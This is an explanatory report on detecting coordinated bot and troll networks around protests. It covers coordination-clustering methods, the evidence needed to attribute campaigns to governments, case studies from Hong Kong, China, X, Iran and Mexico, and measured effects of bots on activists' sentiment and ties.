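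Results on unfamiliar simulated accounts are less encouraging. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that graph-based detectors had F1 scores of 60 to 70 percent on a simulated network of model-run accounts, compared with 85 to 95 percent on older datasets. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A detector with 65 percent precision and 65 percent recall has an F1 score of 65 percent. About a third of the accounts it flags belong to people, and it misses about a third of the bots. Its precision would be lower on a protest hashtag where bots were rarer than in the test data.

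The simulation may be a harder detection problem than activists currently face. Many of the operators that Anthropic and OpenAI caught were careless, and some posted nearly identical material from many accounts. But a detector trained on those accounts would mostly learn to recognise careless operators.

Software that recognises AI-written text would not reliably identify bots, because people also use language models to write. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accounts under a hashtag are model-run bots, and a fifth of the other 950 belong to people who use a chatbot to translate or polish their posts. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag all 50 bots and 190 people, so only 21 percent of the flagged accounts would be bots. The people flagged would include activists who write in a second language to reach readers abroad, and trolls who paste in text from a chatbot, as the Kenyan marketer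 appears to have done.

Detectors that judge one account at a time may become less useful as models improve. Yang and colleagues note that coordinated accounts often look normal when examined individually, and that some researchers now search for accounts that act together.

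## Detecting coordination and proving who is behind it

People run many troll accounts, so no test for automation would catch them, but the accounts still tend to resemble one another. If the same 50 accounts repost the same obscure cartoons every day for a month, they are probably working from one list. Researchers who look for such resemblances don't have to decide whether any single account is a bot. They also don't need to train on accounts already labelled as bots, a requirement that was the weak point of most of the detectors described above.

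### How researchers find accounts that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method and apply it to five cases on Twitter. One concerns the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria's civil war and a target of disinformation campaigns. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that retweeted the same things, in five steps:

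1. Trace: They chose a kind of behaviour that leaves a record, in this case the tweets that each account had retweeted. They left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets.
2. Weights: They turned each account into a list of numbers, one for every tweet in the data. The number is zero if the account did not retweet that tweet. Otherwise it is larger the fewer other accounts retweeted it.
3. Comparison: They calculated how similar each pair of lists was.
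4. Filter: They kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of the links between accounts.
5. Clusters: They treated accounts that remained connected, directly or through other accounts, as one group.

The weighting is a standard formula called TF-IDF. If N accounts are in the data and n of them shared an item, then:

weight = times the account shared the item × log(N / n)

An item that everybody shared has a weight of zero, since log(1) = 0. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, compares account A's weights a with account B's weights b:

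similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

The result is 0 if the two accounts shared nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post under a protest hashtag. Account A retweets a video, a photo, a cartoon and an essay. Account B retweets the video, the cartoon and the essay, and account C retweets the video, the photo and a poem. The video and the photo each got retweets from 500 of the accounts, so each has a weight of log(1,000 / 500), or 0.3. The cartoon, the essay and the poem each got retweets from only ten accounts, so each has a weight of log(1,000 / 10), or 2.

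For A and B, the top of the formula is 0.3² + 2² + 2² = 8.09. The bottom is √8.18 × √8.09 = 8.13, so their similarity is 0.99.

| Pair | Items in common | Similarity if all items count equally | Similarity with rare items weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Video, cartoon, essay | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A and C | Video, photo | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| B and C | Video | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Without weights, A and C look fairly alike, even though the only two things they both shared were also shared by half the accounts using the hashtag. Weighting almost removes the link between them, so any sensible filter leaves just A and B as a cluster.

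Three shared retweets would be poor evidence in practice. Two people who each retweeted only one tweet, and happened to choose the same one, have a similarity of 1 no matter how popular it was. The researchers therefore excluded accounts with little activity.

Because the filter always keeps the strongest 0.5 percent of links, it will find some even under a hashtag where nobody coordinated anything. Pacheco and colleagues proposed a stricter test for future work, which would shuffle the retweets among the accounts at random many times and recalculate the similarities. A link would then count only if it were stronger than chance could easily produce. The threshold would have to be very strict, because the White Helmets data contained 11,669 accounts and therefore about 68 million possible pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any one pair would be expected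 about 68 times.

Researchers can also look for coordination in traces other than retweets. To find groups that promoted cryptocurrencies, Pacheco and colleagues compared the half-hour periods in which accounts posted. In tweets about the 2018 US elections, they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day. They expected operators to vary the wording of posts with language models, but thought the hashtags would stay the same because the campaign still had to reach the same audience. The same reasoning applies to accounts now run by language models.

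The accounts in a campaign may coordinate in several ways at once, and may do so for only a week. Later methods, such as the one in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), therefore track accounts over time and combine evidence from several kinds of behaviour.

### Activists and fans also coordinate

Pacheco and colleagues also studied pictures tweeted about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Twitter gave every upload a new address, so they described each picture by 384 numbers that recorded its colours and treated pictures with the same numbers as copies. This also caught some brightened or cropped copies.

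They found three main clusters, with 315 accounts in all. Two posted pictures against the protests, with Chinese text, and one posted pictures in favour of them, with English text. The method detected coordination, but it could not show whether a government, a marketing company or a group of friends ran any of the clusters. A researcher who had collected only pictures hostile to the protests would have missed the cluster that supported them.

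The largest cluster in the election tweets contained 404 accounts that campaigned for stricter gun control. They posted through the app Backfire Trump, which tweeted to President Donald Trump whenever there was a gun death. Software wrote and sent the posts, and the accounts acted together, but people may have signed up because they agreed with the campaign.

Accounts can be coordinated without individually looking like bots. In two of the three cases the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had low bot scores. In *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, an article on eight astroturfing campaigns, Stier, Keller and colleagues likewise stress that human operators run troll farms.

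A K-pop fan club that asks members to post five hashtags at 8 p.m., or a protest movement that sends supporters a text to copy, would produce the same pattern as a troll farm. The #YaMeCanse activists planned their posts like a media agency. Researchers have to tell such groups from troll farms by hand. They can check whether the request to post was public, whether the accounts existed before the campaign and posted about other things, and whether their owners answer questions. An organised campaign becomes deceptive when it hides who is behind it, which similarity scores do not measure.

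#### 17.5 million comments on European news pages

A study of Iran's protests of early 2026 found genuine supporters and fake accounts working side by side. Journalists at European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on the broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook pages from April 2025 to March 2026, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic.

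The largest coordinated group supported the Iranian opposition and Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. It posted tens of thousands of comments, and one text about Iran's internet shutdown appeared hundreds of times almost unchanged. The journalists also found the hashtag #DigitalBlackoutIran, misspelled with a small "l" in place of the capital "I" of Iran, under posts by at least six broadcasters in several countries. Few people would make that mistake independently, so it deserves a high weight as evidence of coordination. The broadcaster ORF also found traces of the misspelling on the messaging app Telegram but did not find where it began.

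Most of the broadcasters nevertheless concluded that the majority of these accounts probably belonged to real Iranians abroad campaigning together. The German news programme Tagesschau found a group among them that seemed more automated. Its comments arrived within minutes of one another and almost always contained the words "King Reza Pahlavi".

The evidence against the accounts on the other side is stronger. On 24 January, more than 200 accounts replied to a Tagesschau post with the same comment, which wished harsh punishment on every demonstrator in Iran. More than 190 of these comments arrived within one minute. The accounts were new, had posted little and showed signs of being in India, which fits a service that sells comments.

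The timing is good evidence of automation and coordination, but it does not identify the customer. Iran's internet was almost entirely shut down for much of January, which would have hampered an operator inside the country but not one who hired a company abroad. The journalists did not determine who was behind any of the Iranian networks. Separately, ORF investigated a network that posted antisemitic comments and traced it to an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency, but it could not find out who had ordered the antisemitic ones.

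The Iranian opposition's campaign was by far the larger, so ranking the campaigns by size would have put real campaigners at the top of a list of suspects.

### Four claims that need different evidence

To show that government bots attacked a protest, investigators need separate evidence that the accounts were automated, that they were coordinated, that a particular organisation ran them, and that a government ordered the work.

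| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs the accounts | Posting too fast or too long for a person; the posting program used; registration records | Who owns the software, and whether the owner hides |
| The accounts work together | Rare posts, links, pictures or errors in common; shared timing | Whether they are one operator's accounts or supporters with a plan |
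| A named organisation runs them | Login and device records; leaked files; former staff; court files | Whether the organisation had a client |
| A government ordered the work | Written instructions; contracts and payments; testimony from people who received the orders | How high the order came from, if only one office is named |

Automation, coordination and government control can each occur without the others. Leaked emails proved that the Zhanggong commentators were coordinated and worked for the government, but they wrote their posts themselves. Thomas and colleagues showed that the accounts that flooded Moscow's hashtags in 2011 were automated and almost certainly had one owner, but nobody has shown who that was.

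Platforms have the best evidence about who runs accounts because they can see internet addresses, login patterns, devices and connections between accounts, which outsiders cannot. DiResta (2026), who analysed such cases at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the limits of that evidence in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*. Login data might give Twitter confidence that a network worked from China, but it did not always show who ran the network or whether the Chinese government directed it. Addresses can also mislead, as the foreign logins in the Moscow attack did.

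Leaks and defectors may reveal instructions and clients, which login records don't show. Their claims still need checking, because former employees may hold a grudge and usually know only their own part of the work. Company files may contain more sales talk than fact, which is the problem with the GoLaxy documents.

Court files are useful because investigators can compel people to hand over records. South Korea's National Intelligence Service tried to sway the 2012 presidential election with fake grassroots support, according to the German research institute GESIS in its description of a project on astroturfing. Unusually, the court proceedings included a list of accounts that had taken part, so Franziska Keller, Sebastian Stier and colleagues could check which features separated known government accounts from ordinary ones.

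Traces of coordination, such as accounts posting the same message at almost the same time, identified the Korean agents better than the features of individual accounts that bot detectors rely on. The researchers then used those traces to find more accounts that were probably part of the operation. This supports looking for coordination in general, but the agents were people copying text in 2012, and an operator with a language model would leave fewer identical messages.

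Timing is the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect, but it is also easy to overinterpret. Posts that stop for lunch and at weekends suggest paid staff, as they did in Nicaragua. A burst of hostile posts just after a protest begins is much weaker evidence, because loyal citizens, hired trolls, automated news accounts and advertisers who exploit popular topics may all react to the same event.

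Motive is even weaker evidence, because governments benefit from many things they did not arrange. The dispute over Chinese spam on Twitter shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government arranged activity that benefits it.

### Twitter's accusation over Hong Kong, 2019

In August 2019, during Hong Kong's mass protests, Twitter announced that it had identified 936 accounts originating in China that were trying to sow discord in the city. According to Zhang, Twitter said it had "reliable evidence" that they were part of a "significant state-backed information operation". It also suspended a larger, more spam-like network of about 200,000 other accounts before they became "substantially active".

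The 936 accounts were the most active part of the campaign and made up less than half a percent of the total. Most of the 200,000 accounts had done little when Twitter removed them, so the larger number shows how much the campaign had prepared, not how much propaganda people saw.

Twitter also published part of its reasoning. China blocks Twitter, so people there normally have to use a VPN, software that disguises where a connection comes from. Many of the accounts had used one, but some had connected from mainland addresses that the authorities had left unblocked. Ordinary users and spammers would rarely have had such addresses. Facebook then used Twitter's information to investigate and said it had found links to people associated with the Chinese government.

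This is good evidence for a connection to the state. It does not identify the office that gave the orders, and an approved contractor might have had the same kind of access. But two companies with separate records reached similar conclusions, and Twitter published the core accounts' tweets for others to study. Outside researchers found that many of the accounts had earlier posted advertising in other languages, which suggests the operators bought them second-hand. A history of spam therefore does not rule out a connection to a government.

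Twitter disclosed another network in 2020. According to Domino Theory, it had a "highly engaged core network" of 23,750 accounts and roughly 150,000 others that existed to boost them.

### The spam of November 2022

In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid-19 lockdowns. Many turned to Twitter for news that Chinese platforms were deleting. Searches there in Chinese for Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Guangzhou returned many sex advertisements, pictures of women in suggestive poses and fragments of words. Fung's *Twitter searches for China protests bombarded by spam and porn* reports that some disinformation researchers thought at first glance that the Chinese government or its allies were deliberately drowning out the protests.

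Mengyu Dong, a researcher at Stanford University, said that spam advertisements like those on Twitter during the protests in China had existed for years but never in such numbers, and that many came from accounts that had long been silent. An account that specialised in public Chinese data calculated that suspected spam at one point made up more than 95 percent of the "Latest" results for "Beijing" in Chinese, according to Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*. The spam accounts posted at a high and steady rate all day, which suggested automation.

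Other researchers found a more ordinary explanation in commercial spam. Neither The New York Times nor David Thiel of Stanford could find proof that Chinese officials had deployed the bots, and Thiel saw no real surge in spam, according to Futurism. The newspaper's reporters got normal results when they searched for "Beijing" in English. This does little to settle the dispute, because both spammers seeking Chinese-speaking customers and a censor targeting people who read Chinese could be expected to leave English searches alone.

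Evidence from outside China is more useful. Ray Serrato, a former member of Twitter's safety team, noted that searches for major cities in other countries also produced escort advertisements, according to Michigan Public (2022). A censor has no obvious reason to bury news about those cities. When a reporter for the news site Semafor wrote to one of the advertised accounts, whoever ran it asked where in Beijing the potential client was, so that account seems to have been selling something. But this was only one account, and a state operator might also have hired commercial spammers or hidden among them. Some of the bots may also have been prepared for unrest around the Communist Party's congress that October.

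Both sides' data can be right. If spam continued at its usual rate and few people normally used these search terms on Twitter, the results would always have been full of advertisements. Protesters and their supporters would have noticed only when they suddenly needed the results. A high share of spam during a protest is therefore not evidence of a response to the protest. To show a response, researchers would need to know how much spam there was in the weeks before, and whether it grew more for cities with protests than for others. Staff cuts after Elon Musk bought Twitter that October could also have let old spam through.

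DFRLab returned to the question 18 months later in *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024). It thought the Chinese government probably did not operate the spambots that still filled Chinese-language searches on X. Yet the spam had much the same effect as censorship, because it buried authentic posts and had previously made topics hard to follow during demonstrations. Bots were also for sale on the platform, so anyone who wanted that effect could buy them.

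In 2023 the journalist Wenhao Ma described spam and sexual extortion aimed at politically sensitive Chinese-language accounts on X. The abuse drove some prominent people off the platform. According to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, the activists Ma interviewed likewise did not think, from their own experience, that the state ran it directly.

### X's accusations of 2026

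On 30 January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government of using a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts to fill search results with pornography during unrest. He said the aim was to hide real-time information and that X was working on the problem, according to NTD's *China Floods Elon Musk’s X With Porn During Unrest to Bury Dissent* (2026).

X made this claim in replies to users. It was about who controlled the accounts and what they were for, which is the hardest kind of claim to establish. The Strategist, published by the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that X released no data, did not identify the accounts and did not explain how it reached its figure. The estimate's upper limit is twice its lower one, so X was evidently not working from an exact list.

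X could have good evidence. It holds the login and registration records that the researchers in 2022 lacked, and accusing the Chinese government without evidence would be risky for a company. But blaming a government is also more comfortable for X than admitting that its search engine cannot filter out advertisements. Bier joined the company only in July 2025, so the statement was not a first-hand account of 2022.

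X could support the accusation by publishing a sample of the accounts with the times of their posts. If the accounts were quiet for months, became active when protests began and targeted the names of the cities concerned, that would suggest a political purpose. If they advertised every day, a commercial purpose would be more likely. To connect them to the government, X would then need login records from state offices or from unblocked IP addresses of the kind Twitter found in 2019.

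Without such data, outsiders can rely only on impressions. Before the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre in June 2026, the democracy activist Zhou Fengsuo complained that porn bots had become more aggressive and "far more numerous". Zhou may be right, but people look for such spam more carefully at politically sensitive times.

On 27 August 2026, X made its next accusation, against the Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts mentioned earlier. About 200 of these accounts had posted on American AI and energy policy. According to DiResta, they wrote about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies that profited at consumers' expense. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports X's view that these posts could manipulate the American debate.

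The 200 accounts were one in every thousand. Zhang points out that X did not explain how the rest were being used, so nobody outside the company knows whether they were held in reserve, belonged to a spam business or were part of other campaigns. X called the accounts "suspected Chinese", a weaker claim than Twitter made in 2019, and did not publish evidence of who ran or ordered them.

Local residents and campaigners were raising the same objections to data centres as the fake accounts. The takedown shows that someone wanted to amplify those objections, but not that the fake accounts started them. X's owner has a stake in AI, and so gains when opponents of data centres seem to be repeating foreign propaganda. That interest is a reason to want to see the data, though not to reject the finding.

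### When people blame bots too quickly

Because real bot campaigns exist, governments, parties and commentators can claim that a genuine protest is the work of bots and avoid answering its complaints. The claim is easy to make, and it can spread among people who dislike a movement because it lets them dismiss those complaints too.

In October 2026, many people believed they had seen proof that Russia was running social media accounts in foreign political communities. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in communities around Germany's far-right party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views between them, according to *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*,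 published by the social network analysis company Graphika.

The idea was reasonable to test, because if a supplier of bots suddenly loses its servers, its accounts should stop posting, and the drop would show how many there had been. But the most cited chart came from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic, and did not count social media accounts. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, which fell to 0.4 percent of its recent peak on 11 October. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, the program that indexes web pages. One version of the chart, which had 674,000 views, added the Reform UK logo and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed.

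Graphika counted posts instead. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent over the previous 11 weeks, so this drop was not unusual. None of the communities covered by the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

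Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared another chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30 percent and then 56 percent, and called it telling "if confirmed". The chart did not include a platform or source, but the next day the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim under a headline about collapsing pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

Graphika's figures show only that the strikes did not cause the collapse that people described. They do not prove that these communities contain no Russian accounts, because operators can rent servers from many companies and human trolls do not need Yandex's servers. Graphika sells this kind of monitoring, and it used its own maps of communities, which outsiders cannot easily check. It did compare its results with public counts from Reddit.

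In early November 2025, gunmen killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, Mexico, who had demanded tougher action against organised crime. Calls spread online for a "Generation Z" march on 15 November. Before the march, President Claudia Sheinbaum and officials described the movement as artificial, with bots and paid promotion from opponents at home and abroad. Thousands of people then marched in Mexico City.

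Newly created accounts and paid posts would be evidence that somebody had promoted the march, but not of how many marchers came because of that promotion or whether their anger over violence was real. Opposition parties backed the march and many older people joined it, which supports the claim that it was not simply a youth movement but doesn't help establish whether the accounts were automated. To show that bots drove the march, the government would have needed at least to show that people who saw the bots' posts were more likely to turn out than similar people who did not.

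Officials can do the same with protests that they think a foreign enemy has encouraged. Harding (2026), in *Is Iran's 'bot army' to blame for violent protests across Europe?*, reports suspicions that bot farms and pro-Tehran influencers had intensified protests in France and Albania. French public-sector unions had called a national strike for 17 November over wages and the cost of living, after the government offered measures they thought too small. A foreign network might have spread the calls to march or promoted the angriest videos, but the protest had its own organisers and cause. Showing that the network intensified it would require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which the suspicion alone does not provide.

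### What outside researchers can still see

For several years, outsiders could check some of the platforms' accusations. In October 2018, Twitter began releasing the tweets and account details of networks it had removed, as GESIS notes. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, including operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Its researchers sometimes, but not always, confirmed the platform's description, according to DiResta.

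In the last major example, on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers six datasets about fake networks that targeted the US midterm elections. It connected three of them to China and three to Iran. The networks had published 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 percent, received no likes. If Twitter had announced only the number of tweets, the networks would have seemed far more formidable.

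Much of this system has since disappeared. In 2023 X ended free access to its data, which most academic studies had depended on. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The US government dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda. Its opponents accused it of censorship by proxy. DiResta disputes this but is not neutral, having helped run a project that received tips from the centre. By DiResta's account, the centre sent the project 15 relevant tips in 2020, and none included a request to censor anything.

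X's removal of the 200,000 accounts was its first public takedown in years. Without a dataset of the accounts, nobody can compare them with earlier Chinese networks, count their readers or test whether they were connected to the spam of 2022.

#### Methods that still work

Outsiders can still look for unusual patterns in public posts. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, by Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, describes how researchers following the Dutch parliamentary elections of October 2025 mapped who had reposted popular posts on X. They found more than 550 fake accounts that amplified divisive political content. This method works well for finding accounts that boost popular posts, but it would miss a flood like the one in Moscow, where the damage came from large numbers of posts that nobody reposted.

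Journalists can also prompt a platform to act. In early 2026 X suspended a pro-China network, including 27 accounts that posed as Australians, after questions from the Australian news site Crikey. Ella Murray of Clemson University called the network "an AI-powered troll farm". Researchers saw technical and behavioural similarities to Green Cicada, an operation the security company CyberCX identified in 2024, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap*. Similar methods suggest a common operator but do not prove it, because groups copy one another and buy from the same suppliers.

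Owners of large pages can see more than most outsiders. The European broadcasters could study comments on their own pages and knew how their filters worked, but the filters had blocked some abusive comments before they could enter the data, so the count of hostile posts may be too low. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish evidence too, and much of the material on Chinese police teams and contractors comes from their reports. These reports are based on what operators typed into an AI model, which can show their plans and instructions more directly than a platform's login records can. But outsiders cannot inspect the conversations.

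#### The European Union's rules

The strongest legal right of access to platform data is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. It also requires them to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study these risks.

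Non-public platform data could help answer questions that earlier studies of protests left open, such as how many accounts posting under a hashtag shared a device, or how many people a flood of spam reached. But platforms can object to requests for this data on grounds such as security or trade secrets, and login records are among the most sensitive information they hold.

The law also concerns risks within the European Union. A researcher who wants to know whether Chinese spam hides news of protests in China would have to connect the question to the EU, perhaps through Chinese dissidents who live in Europe. Someone studying a crackdown in Kenya or Nicaragua might find it harder to make such a connection.

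In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission was already investigating X's recommendation systems. The Strategist argues that this investigation should also cover Bier's claim about millions of Chinese accounts, because a company that believes a foreign government can disable its search has described a systemic risk. X had published risk assessments under the law by then, but none gave public evidence for the number of accounts or explained how the spam got through.

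## Measured effects on protest movements

Bots might change what people see, how they feel, what they post, whom they stay connected to, and whether they protest. One of these changes does not guarantee the next, since people may see hostile posts without feeling worse, or feel worse and still protest. Researchers have estimated all of these effects except the one on turnout. None of the studies described below tested whether bots changed the number of people at a protest.

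Counting bot posts does not answer any of these questions. For example, Stukal and colleagues' figure of about one extra tweet per Russian pro-government bot measures the operators' effort, but readers may have ignored all of those tweets.

### What people see

The most careful measurement of exposure comes from an election and covers fake accounts, not just bots. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users who answered surveys during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers collected the posts of every account these people followed and looked for those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns, mostly the Internet Research Agency's.

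The respondents' timelines contained about 677,000 Russian posts over eight months. Seventy percent of the respondents had at least one, but 1 percent of them, some 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the posts. Those people averaged roughly 32,000 posts each, and everyone else averaged about 140.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median number of Russian posts was zero. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. These figures also overstate what people read, because they count every post in a timeline, whether or not its owner looked at it.

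Flooding a protest hashtag with bot posts probably spreads exposure more evenly, since anyone who searches for the hashtag sees them. The search records from the Moscow attack do not show which users gave up searching.

### How people feel and what they post

Extinction Rebellion is a climate movement that uses disruptive protest. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, collected 201,010 tweets about its protests from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They classed an account as a bot only if Botometer scored it at least 0.65 and at least one of their own detectors also flagged it. By their count, 48 percent of 93,499 accounts were bots.

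They then compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 who had not, matching users on profile figures such as follower and post counts. They tracked both groups for 30 days before and 30 days after the contact. Merely seeing a bot's post did not count as contact.

The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, for people who had contact) − (after − before, for matched users)

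The study uses the matched users to estimate what would have happened to the others without the bot. The outcome was the tone of each person's tweets about the protests, which software scored from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The averages below come from the simplest model in the preprint, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), which contains the full estimates.

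| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered a bot | −0.022 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Matched users | −0.121 | −0.026 | +0.095 |

The difference between the two changes is −0.112, which Li and colleagues report as a negative effect of bots on sentiment. But the tone of people who answered a bot barely changed. Almost all of the difference comes from the matched users, who started out much more negative and became about as neutral as the others. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the tone of people who answered a bot would otherwise have improved just as much.

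That assumption is shaky. People who happen to be unusually negative one month tend to move back towards the average the next, and those who answered bots had little room to do so. The researchers tested whether the two groups' tone had been moving in parallel before the contact and got a p-value of 0.076, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for concluding that it had not.

The way the preprint handles days without tweets may also affect its results. Its models of tone and activity both use 17,598 daily observations, and the activity model includes days on which a person did not tweet. If the tone model also includes those days and scores them as neutral, someone who began posting equally gloomy tweets on more days would appear to have become more negative.

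This software would score an activist who grew angrier at the government much like one who was becoming disillusioned with the protest. One of the most shared messages in the data urged Americans to vote out "climate crisis denying" Republicans. It supported the protesters, but the tweets that spread it scored well below zero for tone.

The effect also varied with people's views of the movement. At the 0.65 threshold, tone worsened relative to matched users by 0.11 among supporters and 0.24 among neutral users, but not among opponents. At 0.75, the effect on supporters shrank to 0.04, which could be due to chance, and an effect appeared among opponents. Only neutral users showed the effect at every threshold. It is unclear whether the effect on supporters remains after adding controls, because the preprint's column for those estimates repeats the neutral users' figures.

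#### More tweets after some bots, fewer after others

Li and colleagues also examined whether people tweeted more or less after answering a bot. They separated astroturfing bots, which Botometer classifies by their resemblance to known political bots, from other kinds. The table shows the change in tweet numbers relative to matched users, converted from the preprint's estimates without controls.

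| Threshold for calling an account a bot | After answering an astroturfing bot | After answering another kind of bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +92% | −6% (could be chance) |
| 0.70 | +40% | −31% |
| 0.75 | +8% (could be chance) | −28% |

The paper's conclusion that political bots provoke people while other bots silence them fits the middle row best. At a threshold of 0.65 only the increase is clear, and at 0.75 only the decrease is. The true effect of answering a bot should not depend so much on the threshold, so at least some of the pattern probably comes from which accounts each threshold includes.

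Either change could help or harm a protest. Activists may waste the extra tweets arguing with bots, which would suit a government that wants to distract them, or the tweets may bring the movement more attention.

#### Support for the protests did not change

The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to rate each person's support for the protests before and after the contact. Nine percent of those who had answered a bot became more neutral, compared with 10 percent of matched users. Seven percent switched sides, compared with 6 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

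A regression in the preprint points the same way but adds little evidence. The estimated change is zero to three decimal places for both groups in almost every version of the regression. That suggests the data contained one figure per person, repeated for every day. If so, the regression could not have detected a change.

#### Do bots lead the conversation?

Li and colleagues identified four bursts of activity in the data. In three of them, the number of tweets from bots helped to predict the number from people a short time later. This doesn't show that the bots caused the human tweets, because bots react to an event within seconds and would tweet before people even if both were responding to the same news. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for retweets of major news organisations, but news also spreads in other ways.

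The bot labels matter even more in the burst about American politics, where 60 percent of the traffic was people retweeting accounts classed as bots. Most tweets on that subject repeated or slightly varied the single message about voting out Republicans. If the detectors misclassified whoever wrote it, most of the apparent influence of bots in that burst would disappear.

Something similar may have happened across the whole dataset. In the preprint, people's retweets of bots make up 25 percent of all traffic at a threshold of 0.65 and 26 percent at 0.75, but only 3.5 percent at 0.80. A few very popular accounts with scores between 0.75 and 0.80 could explain the sudden drop. The researchers tested their main results only up to a threshold of 0.75.

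### Whom people stay connected to

The same three researchers later studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the death of George Floyd on 25 May 2020, to see whether bots loosen the ties between activists (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*). They collected tweets from 7 and 8 June, just after the biggest day of marches, and linked accounts that had retweeted or quoted one another. They kept a core of 92,078 accounts, each connected to at least two others in the core, and classed 55 percent of these as bots, or 42 percent at a stricter threshold.

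The researchers then looked at the same accounts on 1 and 2 September and used 1 and 2 May as a baseline. They measured ties between people in two ways and left the bots out of both.

For each person, they calculated the clustering of the personal network, meaning how many of the person's contacts were also connected to one another:

clustering = 2e / (k × (k − 1))

Here k is the number of a person's contacts and e is the number of links between those contacts. Four contacts form six pairs. If three pairs are linked in June, the clustering is 0.5, and if only one is still linked in September, it is 0.17. The researchers also identified tightly knit communities and calculated the share of possible links that existed within each one.

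The later study measured a person's contact with bots by counting the links between that person's contacts and bots, excluding the person's own links to bots. This measure is better than the earlier study's because it depends less on the person's own decision to answer a bot. For communities, the later study used the share of all possible links between members and bots that actually existed.

More contact with bots in June was associated with a greater loss of ties by September. The table shows how the estimate changes as the researchers add controls. A negative number means ties declined more, or grew less, where there was more contact. The two columns use different units, so only the changes within each column are comparable.

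| Controls | 3,291 personal networks | 642 communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.282 | −0.871 |
| Earlier cohesion | −0.028 (could be chance) | −0.894 |
| Also account characteristics and, for communities, size | −0.040 | −0.705 |
| Also opinion of the movement | −0.028 (could be chance) | −0.691 |

Controlling for how tightly knit people's personal networks already were reduces the estimated effect of bots on those networks by nine tenths, because people with tightly knit networks had both more contact with bots and more ties to lose. The remaining effect is small and close to the smallest the data can distinguish from chance.

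The result for communities is more robust. It remains clear after all the controls and is larger when the researchers count only retweets about the movement in September. The size of the estimates suggests that the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the density of bot links. If so, a community with typical bot contact lost about 7 percentage points more of its possible links than one with none. But the estimate falls by about two fifths at stricter thresholds, and all the variables together explain only about 7 percent of the differences between communities.

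#### Were supporters hit hardest?

Li and colleagues conclude that the loss of ties was concentrated among the movement's supporters. For personal networks, their model does show a significant difference between supporters and others, with estimates that imply a slope of −0.06 for supporters and +0.15 for everyone else. They describe the relationship among the others as flatter, but the positive slope means that these people's networks became more tightly knit where there was more contact with bots. This is hard to explain if bots simply made conversation between people less rewarding, as Li and colleagues suggest.

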